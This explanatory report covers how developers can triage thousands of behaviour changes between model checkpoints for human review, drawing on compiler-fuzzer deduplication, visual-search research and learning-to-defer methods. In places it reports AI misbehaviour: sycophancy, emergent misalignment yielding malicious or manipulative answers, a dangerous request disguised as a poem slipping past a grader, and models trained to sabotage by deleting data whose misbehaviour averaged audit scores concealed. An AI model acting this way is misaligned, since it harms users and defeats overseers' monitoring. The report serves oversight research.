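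The simplest measure of persistence is the number of rises in a row. If a behaviour hasn't changed, the probability that six measurements will be in ascending order, giving five consecutive rises, is 1 in 720. Among 3,000 unchanged behaviours, about four would do this by chance. But noise also interrupts real trends. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, a true rise of 0.5 points per checkpoint shows up as a fall more than a third of the time, so most such drifts would not produce five rises in a row.

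Fitting a straight line to all the measurements works better. With the same noise, the slope has a standard error of about 0.3 points per checkpoint after five checkpoints and 0.11 after ten. A true slope of 0.5 points per checkpoint is therefore hard to tell from noise after five checkpoints but clear after ten. Testing thousands of slopes at every checkpoint also calls for the online false-discovery methods described earlier.

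The slope can then go into the expected-loss score. A 0.5-point rise in agreement with false claims adds only 250 cases per million conversations, far below the 5,600 that D scored. If the trend continued for 20 checkpoints, it would add 5,000. Such forecasts are safest over a few checkpoints, because trends often level off. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, refusals fell quickly at first and then stabilised.

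If a small change persists across checkpoints, that is a good reason to review it sooner, but a serious change shouldn't have to wait for evidence that it persists. GPT-4o's sycophancy reached users in a single update. If a developer waited for a second checkpoint to confirm difference F, a model that had helped with a dangerous request would stay in use in the meantime.

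## Whether a difference repeats one already in the queue

A queue can contain the same change many times, as happened when Pope and colleagues gave a model a single persona. Their pipeline writes each hypothesis independently, and hypotheses that combine several clues, such as tone and content, do better on its test, so the descriptions overlap. On average, a hypothesis written for one group of prompts had an AUC of 0.94 on that group and 0.88 on the others, so reading a second one often adds little.

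One change can also appear under different names. Of the six example differences that Kempf and colleagues give between the two Gemini versions, five are the same move towards structured formatting, though one of those five is worded as the older version's preference for continuous narrative. In the running example, suppose the training for shorter, better-organised replies produced 2,000 of the 3,000 differences. If a reviewer picked 60 differences at random, about 40 would come from that training.

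### 3,799 failing tests from 46 bugs

Compiler developers have the same problem. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. To find compiler bugs, developers use a fuzzer, which generates random programs and records those the compiler gets wrong.

In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) ran a fuzzer called Csmith on an old version of the GCC compiler for a few days and collected 3,799 failing tests, which came from only 46 bugs. Some bugs turned up thousands of times more often than others. Several industrial developers had stopped using Csmith because sorting through its results took too much time, even though it was still finding bugs.

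The team first shrank each test by deleting everything the failure didn't depend on. This made many tests identical and left 1,979. The team then tried several measures of distance between tests, including:

- edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another, applied to the tests and to the compiler's error messages;
- the difference in how often each of the compiler's internal functions ran, with less weight on functions that most tests use.

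The researchers put the tests in an order that kept similar ones apart, then counted how many a person would have to read to see every bug at least once.

| | Tests after shrinking | Bugs | Tests read, random order | Tests read, best ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler crashes | 704 | 11 | 491 | 15 |
| Compiler produces wrong code | 1,275 | 35 | 1,204 | 460 |

The improvement was 32-fold for crashes, which were easier because the error message often identified the bug. Wrong code comes with no message, so it is a closer parallel to a change in a model's behaviour. The improvement for wrong code was 2.6-fold, and 460 tests is still far more than a review budget of 60. Over the first 50 tests, though, the reader had seen nearly twice as many bugs on average as with a random order.

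Chen and colleagues picked the best distance measure after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. Every measure they tried beat random order for wrong code, but seven did worse than random order for a JavaScript engine they also tested.

Shrinking the tests was essential, because without it many orderings of the JavaScript tests were worse than random. Irrelevant code outweighed the code that caused the failure. A hypothesis that mixes tone, length and content has a similar problem, so it makes sense to split it into single claims before measuring distances. But shrinking can also change which bug a test triggers, as it did for 23% of the JavaScript tests. Similarly, a developer who shortens "leaves out warnings and closing remarks" to "shorter replies" ends up describing a different change.

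### Furthest-point-first ordering

The ordering that Chen and colleagues used is called furthest-point-first. It works as follows:

1. Put any item at the top of the list.
2. For each remaining item, find its distance to the nearest item already in the list.
3. Add the item for which that distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every item is in the list.

Suppose a queue contains four differences. P1 and P2 are 0.1 apart. Q is 0.7 from both. R is 0.9 from P1, 0.85 from P2 and 0.5 from Q. Starting from P1, the distances to the nearest listed item are:

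| Already in the list | P2 | Q | R | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | R |
| P1, R | 0.1 | 0.5 | | Q |
| P1, R, Q | 0.1 | | | P2 |

The order is P1, R, Q, P2. A reviewer with time for three would skip only P2, which is almost the same as P1. The reviewer can also use the distances to help decide where to stop, since a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 means the rest of the list closely resembles what they have already read.

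The method assumes that the further apart two items are, the more likely they are to have different causes. Pei, Christi and colleagues state this assumption in *Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails*. They tried to make the distances more reliable by comparing several partly shrunken copies of each test instead of one. Averaging over the copies revealed more bugs early in the list but fewer later, which suits someone who will read only the top. A developer could likewise compare several pairs of replies for each difference instead of a single description.

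Furthest-point-first favours unusual items. *Fuzzers Need Taming*, a blog post about the compiler study, argues that this is an advantage because many bugs appear only once, so an isolated test is likely to be interesting. But every item in that study was a real failure. In a list of behavioural differences, an isolated item may be a grading error or a garbled description, so the statistical tests should be run first. The ordering also ignores severity, so it would put a strange punctuation habit ahead of a second, slightly different kind of dangerous advice.

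Chen and colleagues found they could also move known bugs down the list by treating a few examples of each as already read. A checkpoint reviewer could do the same with intended changes, but anything resembling those changes would move down too.

### Clustering with one summary per cluster

A more obvious approach is to sort the items into clusters and read one from each. Chen and colleagues tried this first. Their program chose the number of clusters, and they took the test nearest the centre of each. Clustering was slower, taking 17 minutes compared with 4 seconds on one set of wrong-code data. Even at its best, it also missed at least 15 of the 35 wrong-code bugs and three of the 28 JavaScript bugs.

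Their explanation is that clustering programs are designed to find groups of a reasonable size, but many bugs had only one or two tests. A lone test ends up in a larger cluster, where nobody reads it because it isn't near the centre. They tested only one modern clustering program in depth, and another might do better.

The note-taking method of Kempf and colleagues clusters differences too, and it could lose rare ones at three points:

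- Their clustering program, HDBSCAN, can leave isolated notes out of every cluster.
- The summary of each cluster covers only its shared theme, so it leaves out whatever only a few members have in common.
- The method discards a cluster if fewer than 65% of its notes name the same version. Suppose the new version adds warnings to recipes but drops them from medical answers. If the notes on warnings split 55 to 45, the whole cluster disappears.

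The 65% rule removes a lot of noise, and a list of summaries is much easier to read than a list of single examples. Pope and colleagues' pipeline merges hypotheses with similar scores into at most eight groups, which they use mainly to check a written overview. That is a sensible use for clusters, but treating a cluster's summary as a substitute for its members is riskier.

### Grouping by shared cause

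Two differences can look unrelated but come from the same fault in training. Finding that fault would let a developer fix both at once. Programmers can look for shared causes with bisection, a binary search through past code changes for the one that made a test fail. In *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it on 1,235 failing programs from 29 GCC bugs. They measured the distance between two programs as the time between the GCC changes that made each one fail. They then ranked the programs furthest-point-first, putting next whichever was furthest from those already ranked.

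This method revealed 24 bugs in the first 64 programs, but finding all 29 took 1,027 programs on average, compared with 490 for Chen and colleagues' method. The last few bugs were hard to find because one compiler change can introduce or expose several bugs, and programs that fail because of those bugs then have a distance of zero and look like duplicates. Zhou and colleagues added a second clue, the smallest set of compiler optimisations needed to trigger each failure, which reduced the average to 176.

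Bisection is likely to merge even more differences when applied to models, because hundreds may begin between the same two saved checkpoints. If the pet word appears early in training and the reckless money advice much later, they probably have different causes, but appearing together would be very weak evidence that they share one.

A second way to find shared causes is to intervene and see what changes. Holmes and Groce, in *Using mutants to help developers distinguish and debug (compiler) faults*, made many small changes to a compiler and recorded which failures each one repaired. Their distance between two failures is:

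distance = changes that repair only one of them / changes that repair at least one

If two failures are each repaired by 100 changes, and 90 of those changes repair both, the distance between the failures is 20 / 110, or 0.18. A single shared repair is weak evidence that two failures are related, because turning off all optimisation repairs many unrelated failures, but many shared repairs are much stronger evidence. On two compilers, this measure ordered failures better than the best earlier measures.

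The nearest equivalent for a language model is steering its features up or down. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. The test prompts ranged from hangover remedies to what the model would do as ruler of the world, so a comparison tool could easily have reported the effects of this one cause as a dozen separate differences.

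In the running example, a developer could turn down such a feature and check whether the reckless money advice (D) and any new bad medical advice both disappear. If both do, they probably share a cause, provided that turning down other features doesn't have the same effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show that misalignment can have several distinct causes. They selected about 30 suspicious features in each of four open models. A fifth of these could produce misalignment on their own, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In one Gemma model, three features gave three different kinds of bad answer to the same prompt: a wish to be worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and a call for mass mobilisation. Treating "misalignment" as a single cause would have merged these three kinds of answer.

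The size of a feature's shift in training didn't predict how strongly the feature caused misalignment, so a developer can't assume the largest shift is the cause. Some features caused misalignment when turned up but didn't consistently remove it when turned down. So two differences may still be related even if steering removes only one of them.

Differences with the same cause can also vary greatly in severity. Vetter and colleagues found that the same training strengthened features for sarcasm and for manipulation. A reviewer who saw only a sarcastic reply as the example for a group containing both would probably dismiss the group.

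### Missing warnings in a cluster of shorter replies

Difference B, the shorter replies, is a hard case for all these methods. Suppose its cluster contains 400 pairs of old and new replies. In 392, the new reply drops a closing summary or a repeated point. In the other eight, it drops a safety warning, for example that mixing two cleaning products releases a poisonous gas. The label "shorter replies" is accurate for all 400, and the developer wanted shorter replies, so a reviewer has good reason to move on.

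The pair nearest the centre of the cluster would almost certainly be harmless. A reviewer who read five pairs at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a missing warning, and would need to read about 125 to have a 95% chance.

Furthest-point-first may not help either. Suppose P1 in the worked example is "shorter replies" and P2 is "shorter replies about cleaning products". Their descriptions are nearly identical, so they are 0.1 apart and P2 comes last. Measuring the distance between the deleted passages would separate P1 from P2, but the developer would have to think of it. Grouping by cause would correctly put all 400 pairs together, because the training for brevity removed both the summaries and the warnings.

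A better safeguard is to show the reviewer the worst member of each cluster as well as a typical one. A model grader can find the worst one by scoring how much the change in each pair could harm a user. It doesn't have to recognise all eight missing warnings, because one is enough to alert the reviewer.

The grader will also make mistakes. If it recognises 70% of the missing warnings and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs, it will flag about six real cases and four false ones. One flagged pair picked at random would be a real case about 60% of the time, and three flagged pairs would include at least one real case more than 90% of the time. These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent. If it can't recognise that the two cleaning products are dangerous together, it may miss all eight real cases.

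The main drawback is the added reading time. If three extra pairs take three minutes, each cluster takes 13 minutes instead of ten. Sixty clusters would then take 13 hours instead of ten, or the reviewer could cover 46 clusters in ten hours. Worst examples can also make a harmless cluster look alarming, so the reviewer should see how many pairs the grader flagged out of the total. After confirming that some warnings are missing, the reviewer can split those pairs off as a separate difference, "leaves out safety warnings", with its own severity and exposure. The rest of B can then move down the queue as an intended change.

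## How human and model reviewers miss serious changes

A reviewer may fail to recognise a serious difference even when it is near the top of the queue. The reviewer may skim because the queue is long, or stop expecting serious differences because they are rare. The reviewer may also believe a program that wrongly labelled the difference harmless. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies, since shortening the queue won't correct a wrong label.

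### Rare items are easy to miss

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects in pictures a little like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

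Much rarer targets are hard to study because each volunteer would need thousands of trials to see a few of them. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rays of luggage. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarer group included 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items.

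In the game, how well players detected a particular item depended on how often that item appeared, even though they encountered forbidden items overall much more often. If reviewers behave the same way, someone who regularly finds reckless advice in the queue could still miss help with a dangerous request, such as difference F. But the players had little at stake, so professionals might do better.

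A vague description makes rare targets even harder to find. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, volunteers searched for both specific objects and anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets were rarer, they missed 37.5% of those targets but only 5% of the specific objects. This is another reason to make the entries on a must-review list specific.

### Hasty answers and real misses

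Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of these misses are accidental keypresses. People who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. To test this, they had 20 volunteers search for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

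| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns are for the group that could correct its answers. These volunteers fixed most of their misses on the rarest targets, and the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant. Volunteers who couldn't correct their answers still slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them they had made one.

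Later studies found that letting people correct their answers reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, added images of a cancer to real breast X-rays and let 24 volunteers correct their answers. After corrections, people missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the X-rays contained one, and 10.2% when 2% did. Kunar and colleagues also cite eye-tracking work in which most misses happened because people stopped searching before they had looked at the target, so they had nothing to correct.

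The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. A miss can come from a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from a non-target, or from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before saying "present". The rarity of targets had a large effect on the criterion and no significant effect on sensitivity.

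A stricter criterion alone can roughly double the number of misses. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for pictures without a target and 2 for pictures with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the reviewer answers "present" whenever suspicion exceeds 1, they will miss 16% of targets and raise false alarms on 16% of the other pictures. If they wait until suspicion exceeds 1.5, they will miss 31% and raise false alarms on 7%.

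The published effect is probably somewhat too large, because the smaller studies in the review tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The shift itself seems real, since it appeared across many kinds of pictures and the review found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

### From pictures to transcripts

All of these experiments used visual tasks, so applying their results to people who read transcripts is an inference. There are good arguments for and against it.

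Reviewers may miss serious changes because such changes are rare. The main argument for this is that rarity reduces people's willingness to say a target is present more than it reduces their ability to see it. A reader who has judged 200 differences harmless could become just as reluctant to call the next one serious.

The main reason to doubt that the effect applies to checkpoint review is that the volunteers answered within a few seconds, while a checkpoint reviewer may spend ten minutes on a difference. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it applied even to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Evidence from clinics is mixed. In one study that Kunar and colleagues describe, researchers added 50 X-rays with cancers to a screening service's normal work over six months, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Another study, which varied how often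 chest images showed disease, found almost no effect.

The effect may even be the opposite. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began including milder cases in it. Reading differences one by one and judging each as serious or harmless is arguably closer to this task than to searching a suitcase. A reviewer who rarely sees anything serious might then start calling rude replies serious, which would waste time but wouldn't make them miss a dangerous one.

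Which of these happens seems to depend on feedback. In the review, the shift towards "absent" was much larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, presumably because they kept being told that "absent" was correct. Checkpoint reviewers seldom get such feedback, so 30% is a poor estimate of how much they would miss. A developer would have to measure the rate with its own reviewers.

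### Remedies for the low-prevalence effect

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce how often people miss rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. For checkpoint review, the equivalent would be to begin each session with a dozen old differences, half of them serious, and tell the reviewer the answers.

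A more recent paper, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, compared ordinary search with "similarity search" in three experiments with 125 adults in total. In similarity search, people pick the item most like the target in every picture, whether or not the target is there. The low-prevalence effect was strong with ordinary instructions but was not detectable with similarity search.

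One explanation is that people can no longer answer "absent" quickly, because they have to compare the items first. A reviewer could work in the same way by looking at ten differences at a time and choosing the one closest to an entry on the must-review list, even if all ten seem harmless. This would reduce 300 differences to 30 for close reading. Two serious differences could appear in the same ten, so the reviewer should be free to choose more than one.

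A second reading helps only with some kinds of misses. *Errors in visual search* reports that people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets each time. If a reviewer misses half of the serious differences at random, a second independent reading would raise the share caught from 50% to 75%. If the reviewer misses them because they are hard to notice, like the missing warnings in difference B, a second reading may add nothing, and pointing out the deleted passage would probably help more.

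### A queue of 60 and a queue of 300

Hospital staff and computer-security teams often complain of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows too many warnings, most of them false. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a similar "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. They recommend training supervisors to notice fatigue and rotating them before their attention fades.

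There is little direct evidence about people who review large amounts of AI output. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), most research on the subject is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced programmers, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents. The programmers found the agents' code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews can't show how many faults the programmers missed.

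An invented case shows how a longer queue can lead to fewer discoveries. Suppose that 10 of the 3,000 differences in the running example are serious, and the developer can choose between two cut-offs:

| | Queue of 60 | Queue of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious differences in the queue | 7 | 9 |
| Prevalence | 12% | 3% |
| Share the reviewer recognises | 90% | 50% |
| Serious differences caught | 6.3 | 4.5 |

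Recall, the share of serious differences that reach a person, is 70% for the short queue and 90% for the long one. A developer who looked only at recall would choose the long queue and catch fewer serious differences. To catch as many with the long queue, the reviewer would have to recognise at least 70% of the serious differences in it.

The 90% and 50% are assumptions, and they depend on how the reviewer works. In ten hours, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of 60 differences but only two minutes on each of 300, so a drop from 90% to 50% is plausible if the reviewer spreads that time over the whole queue. A reviewer who read the top 60 carefully and went further only if time remained would still catch 6.3. The longer list does harm when the reviewer reads the top faster to reach the bottom, which is a common reaction.

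Tiredness adds to the problem, but perhaps less than people expect. One of the papers on AI deferral discussed below cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. But Kunar and colleagues cite a study of more than a million women's breast X-rays in which readers' cancer detection didn't decline as they spent longer on the task. The study is much stronger evidence than the single case, though professional readers may avoid tiredness partly by working in sessions of sensible length.

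### Trust in an automated label

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it's wrong. OpenAI made a related mistake with GPT-4o when it trusted good test results over its expert testers' doubts.

Kunar and colleagues measured how computer suggestions affect people's search for cancer. In one experiment, volunteers looked for a single type of cancer in 5,000 X-rays, 2% of which contained it. A red box marked places that a computer supposedly found suspicious. Of the 100 cancers, 60 were inside a box, 20 were on an X-ray with the box in the wrong place, and 20 were on an X-ray without a box. In another experiment, volunteers looked for a range of cancerous and benign lumps. The table shows the share of cancers missed when targets were rare and, for comparison, the results of separate experiments without boxes.

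| | One type of cancer | A range of lumps |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on this X-ray | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| No boxes in the experiment | 10.2% | 20.0% |

Correct boxes helped a great deal in both experiments. With one type of cancer, a missing box did the most harm. People missed 25.8% of the cancers when the computer left an X-ray unmarked, compared with 10.2% in the experiment that never used boxes. They seem to have assumed that an unmarked X-ray was clear. Across all 100 cancers, the miss rate with boxes was about 11.5%, so a computer that marked 60% of the cancers correctly produced no overall gain.

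This comparison is only suggestive because it involves different volunteers and a much longer task. The range of lumps also didn't show the same pattern, as the misplaced box harmed performance the most there. It also raised the false-alarm rate on X-rays without a lump from 32.2% to 47.0%.

Both experiments suggest that labels help checkpoint reviewers catch dangers a program can recognise, but may make them worse at catching other dangers. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A simple precaution is to have reviewers write down their judgement before seeing the label. This takes a few seconds, and a disagreement between the two is a good reason to look again.

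### A randomised trial of triage

The strongest evidence that automated triage can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every X-ray there. The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each examination. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how it worked:

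1. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which they were told to display only after reading the images themselves.
4. The radiologists were to call a woman back for tests if her score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They made every final decision.

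| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Cancers found per 1,000 readings rose from 2.4 to 5.5.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. A better test is how many cancers are found between screenings, because radiologists missed them or they weren't yet visible at the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that triage wasn't much worse. Screening caught 80.5% of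 all cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". They hoped readers would miss fewer cancers in examinations they knew were high-risk and raise fewer false alarms in those they knew were low-risk. This makes some use of the low-prevalence effect, since a short queue in which cancers are fairly common keeps the reader alert. The radiologists didn't simply follow the system, and called back only 38.9% of the women with scores in the top 1% or so.

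The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from the marks on the images. An important difference from checkpoint triage is that a radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, and the AI system removed only second readings. A developer with time to review 60 of 3,000 differences leaves 98% unread. Doctors also know what breast cancer looks like and eventually learn which women had it, so engineers can train and test the AI system on large numbers of confirmed cases. Nobody has a comparable collection of dangerous changes between checkpoints.

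The radiologists found more cancers of most types with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on an X-ray. That difference could easily be chance, but it shows why a developer should count missed cases separately for each kind of danger.

### Deciding when to use a person

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that studies which cases a model should handle and which it should pass to a person. The basic rule gives each case to the model or person most likely to be right. If one expert is better than the model and all other experts, the rule sends that expert every case, which is impossible in practice.

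Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, include the limits on people's time in a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the right answer for each case, and another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each person is to make a mistake on it. A program then looks for the assignment with the lowest total expected cost that gives nobody more cases than they can handle:

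expected cost of a case = cost of a mistake × probability that whoever handles it is wrong

Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two differences:

| | Cost of a mistake | Model is right | Person is right | Cost saved by using the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 95% | 97% | 0.2 |
| Y | 4 | 60% | 90% | 1.2 |

The reviewer should take Y because the model already handles X almost as well as a person, even though a mistake on X would be worse. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

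The calculation is reliable only if its probabilities are accurate. A developer could check the model's 60% for reckless money advice against past reviews, but nobody can know whether the model is right 95% or 20% of the time about a danger that has appeared only once, such as F. A must-review list should therefore override the calculation.

DeCCaF limits how many cases a person gets but assumes that the person is as accurate on the last as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption in a method called FALCON. In their simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

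accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(steepness × (cases read − midpoint)))

In one of their example curves, a reviewer's accuracy falls from a peak of 95% to a floor of 50%, with a steepness of 0.09. If the midpoint is 100 cases, accuracy is about 94% after 60 cases, 73% after 100 and 51% after 140. A model that is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than this reviewer after about 92 cases.

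Each case sent to the person makes them slightly worse at all later ones, so FALCON has to plan ahead. It learns by trial and error to save the person's fresh attention for difficult cases, within set limits on how many cases they handle. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods at every level of human involvement they tested, and that it also worked with simulated people whose fatigue patterns weren't included in its training.

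These people were all simulated, with errors drawn at random from the curve. Data from the million breast X-rays suggest that some real readers don't tire in this way. FALCON also optimises for accuracy, which is the wrong goal when serious cases are rare. If 10 of 3,000 differences are serious, calling all 3,000 harmless would be 99.7% accurate. Combining FALCON's fatigue curve with DeCCaF's costs would make sense for checkpoint triage.

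### Model graders as first readers

A model grader could read all 3,000 differences and pass the worst to a person. It costs little, doesn't get bored, and does better than people at some tasks. For example, the language model that Ye and colleagues tested predicted side effects of training better than machine-learning researchers did.

Developers often defend graders by citing how often they agree with people. Yang and colleagues' grader agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time, which is good for checking ordinary requirements. In a queue with few serious items, such a figure means very little. Here are two invented graders working on the 3,000 differences, 10 of which are serious:

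| | Serious differences flagged | Harmless differences flagged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that calls everything harmless | 0 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Cautious grader | 9 | 150 | 95.0% |

The useless grader has the higher agreement, so a developer should instead measure what share of known serious cases a grader catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The cautious grader flags 159 differences, so someone still has to rank them to fit a budget of 60.

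A model may be a poor choice for ranking behaviour changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, picked an extra line break as one of the three most interesting differences between two models.

Models also tend to prefer their own outputs. In triage, this could make a grader too lenient when a new checkpoint behaves more like the grader. For instance, a grader that tends to agree with users may rate the increase in agreement with false claims (E) as an improvement in tone. Using a grader from another developer reduces this risk, though models trained on similar text may still share some habits.

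Blind spots that the grader shares with the model under test are more dangerous. In difference F, suppose the new checkpoint helped because it didn't recognise a dangerous request written as a poem. A grader from the same family may make the same mistake and label the reply harmless, which would keep it out of the review queue.

A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two graders each miss 20% of serious differences, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 4% of them. If they miss the same ones, that figure rises to 20%, and their agreement makes the wrong label look more trustworthy. A developer can measure the overlap by giving both graders the same set of known serious replies, including some in unusual forms such as poems, and counting how many both miss.

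## Dividing the review budget and checking what was discarded

A developer with 3,000 differences and time to read 60 has to combine the criteria. One option is to give every difference a single weighted score and send the top 60 to a person. Another is to set up several queues, each with its own rule and some of the 60 places reserved for it.

### What each rule would send to a person

Suppose a reviewer has time to check only two of the six differences in the running example. The size of a difference here means the number of replies it affects.

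| | Size | Regression | Expected loss | Must-review list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tables | Read | | | |
| B: shorter replies | Read | | | |
| C: pet word | | | | |
| D: reckless money advice | | Tied | Read | |
| E: agreement with a false claim | | Tied | Read | |
| F: help with a dangerous request | | Tied | | Read |

Ranking by size fills both review places with changes the developer wanted. Ranking by regression leaves three differences tied for the two places. Ranking by expected loss selects D and E, which scored 5,600 and 4,500, and leaves out F, which scored 1,000. The must-review list includes only F, because it is a weakened refusal, so one place stays empty. None of these rules selects the pet word, although frequent mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models turned out to be a sign of a faulty reward.

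### One score or several queues

A single score gives two differences the same rank if they have the same exposure, change in frequency and harm per case, whoever is on duty. Anyone can recompute an old ranking or check how it would have changed with other weights. If the weights are right, a single score also makes the best use of the reviewer's time, because any review slot reserved for another purpose goes to a difference with a lower expected loss.

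Separate queues are useful because the weights may be wrong. Suppose a model grader files 200 changes in how the model treats upset users under "tone", which has a weight close to zero. If reviewers chose changes by a single score, they would see none of the 200, at this checkpoint or any later one. If they filled six places at random, they would have a 34% chance of seeing at least one, and an 88% chance over five checkpoints with the same mistake.

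*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which averaging scores hid serious behaviour. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent tested all five and produced a summary report and average scores for various kinds of bad behaviour. The report and averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages obscured it because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways.

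A human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours, mainly by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The auditor found many of the incriminating examples using a separate score for "bizarre behaviour". The agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. Many ordinary values can outweigh one alarming value when scores are averaged over conversations, and the same can happen when the features of a difference are weighted, though the two methods are different.

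The choice depends on how far the developer can trust its weights. F's weight is uncertain enough that F could rank first or last among D, E and F. When weights are this uncertain, separate queues are safer, and the developer can still use the score to rank differences within each queue. A developer that could check its weights against years of reviewed differences would have less need for reserved places.

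### One way to divide 60 places

| Places | How to fill them | From the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Matches with the must-review list | F |
| 30 | Highest expected loss among the rest | D and E |
| 9 | Most unusual, or least like those already chosen | Possibly missing warnings split off from B |
| 6 | Random choice from everything left | Possibly C |

The order of selection matters because no difference should take up two places. To fill the nine places for unusual differences, the developer can use furthest-point-first ordering and treat the first 45 choices as already read.

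A person reviews everything on the must-review list, so the 15 places set aside for it are only a forecast. If 20 differences match the list, the expected-loss queue loses five places, and if only eight match, it gains seven.

All four numbers are judgements, as are the harm weights and the entries on the list. No calculation shows that nine unusual items are better than five or fifteen. Some evidence supports including both unusual and random items. *Hodoscope* (2026) tests ways of finding misbehaviour in records of what AI agents did, including one that spreads the reader's attention over dissimilar actions. On three sets of records, the reader reached the first case of misbehaviour after 0.007% to 0.151% of the text with this method, compared with 0.344% to 0.725% in random order. A method based on clustering beat random order on two sets but needed more than three times as much text as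 random order on the third. A plausible ranking can therefore do worse than random order, and a developer who never reads items at random may not notice.

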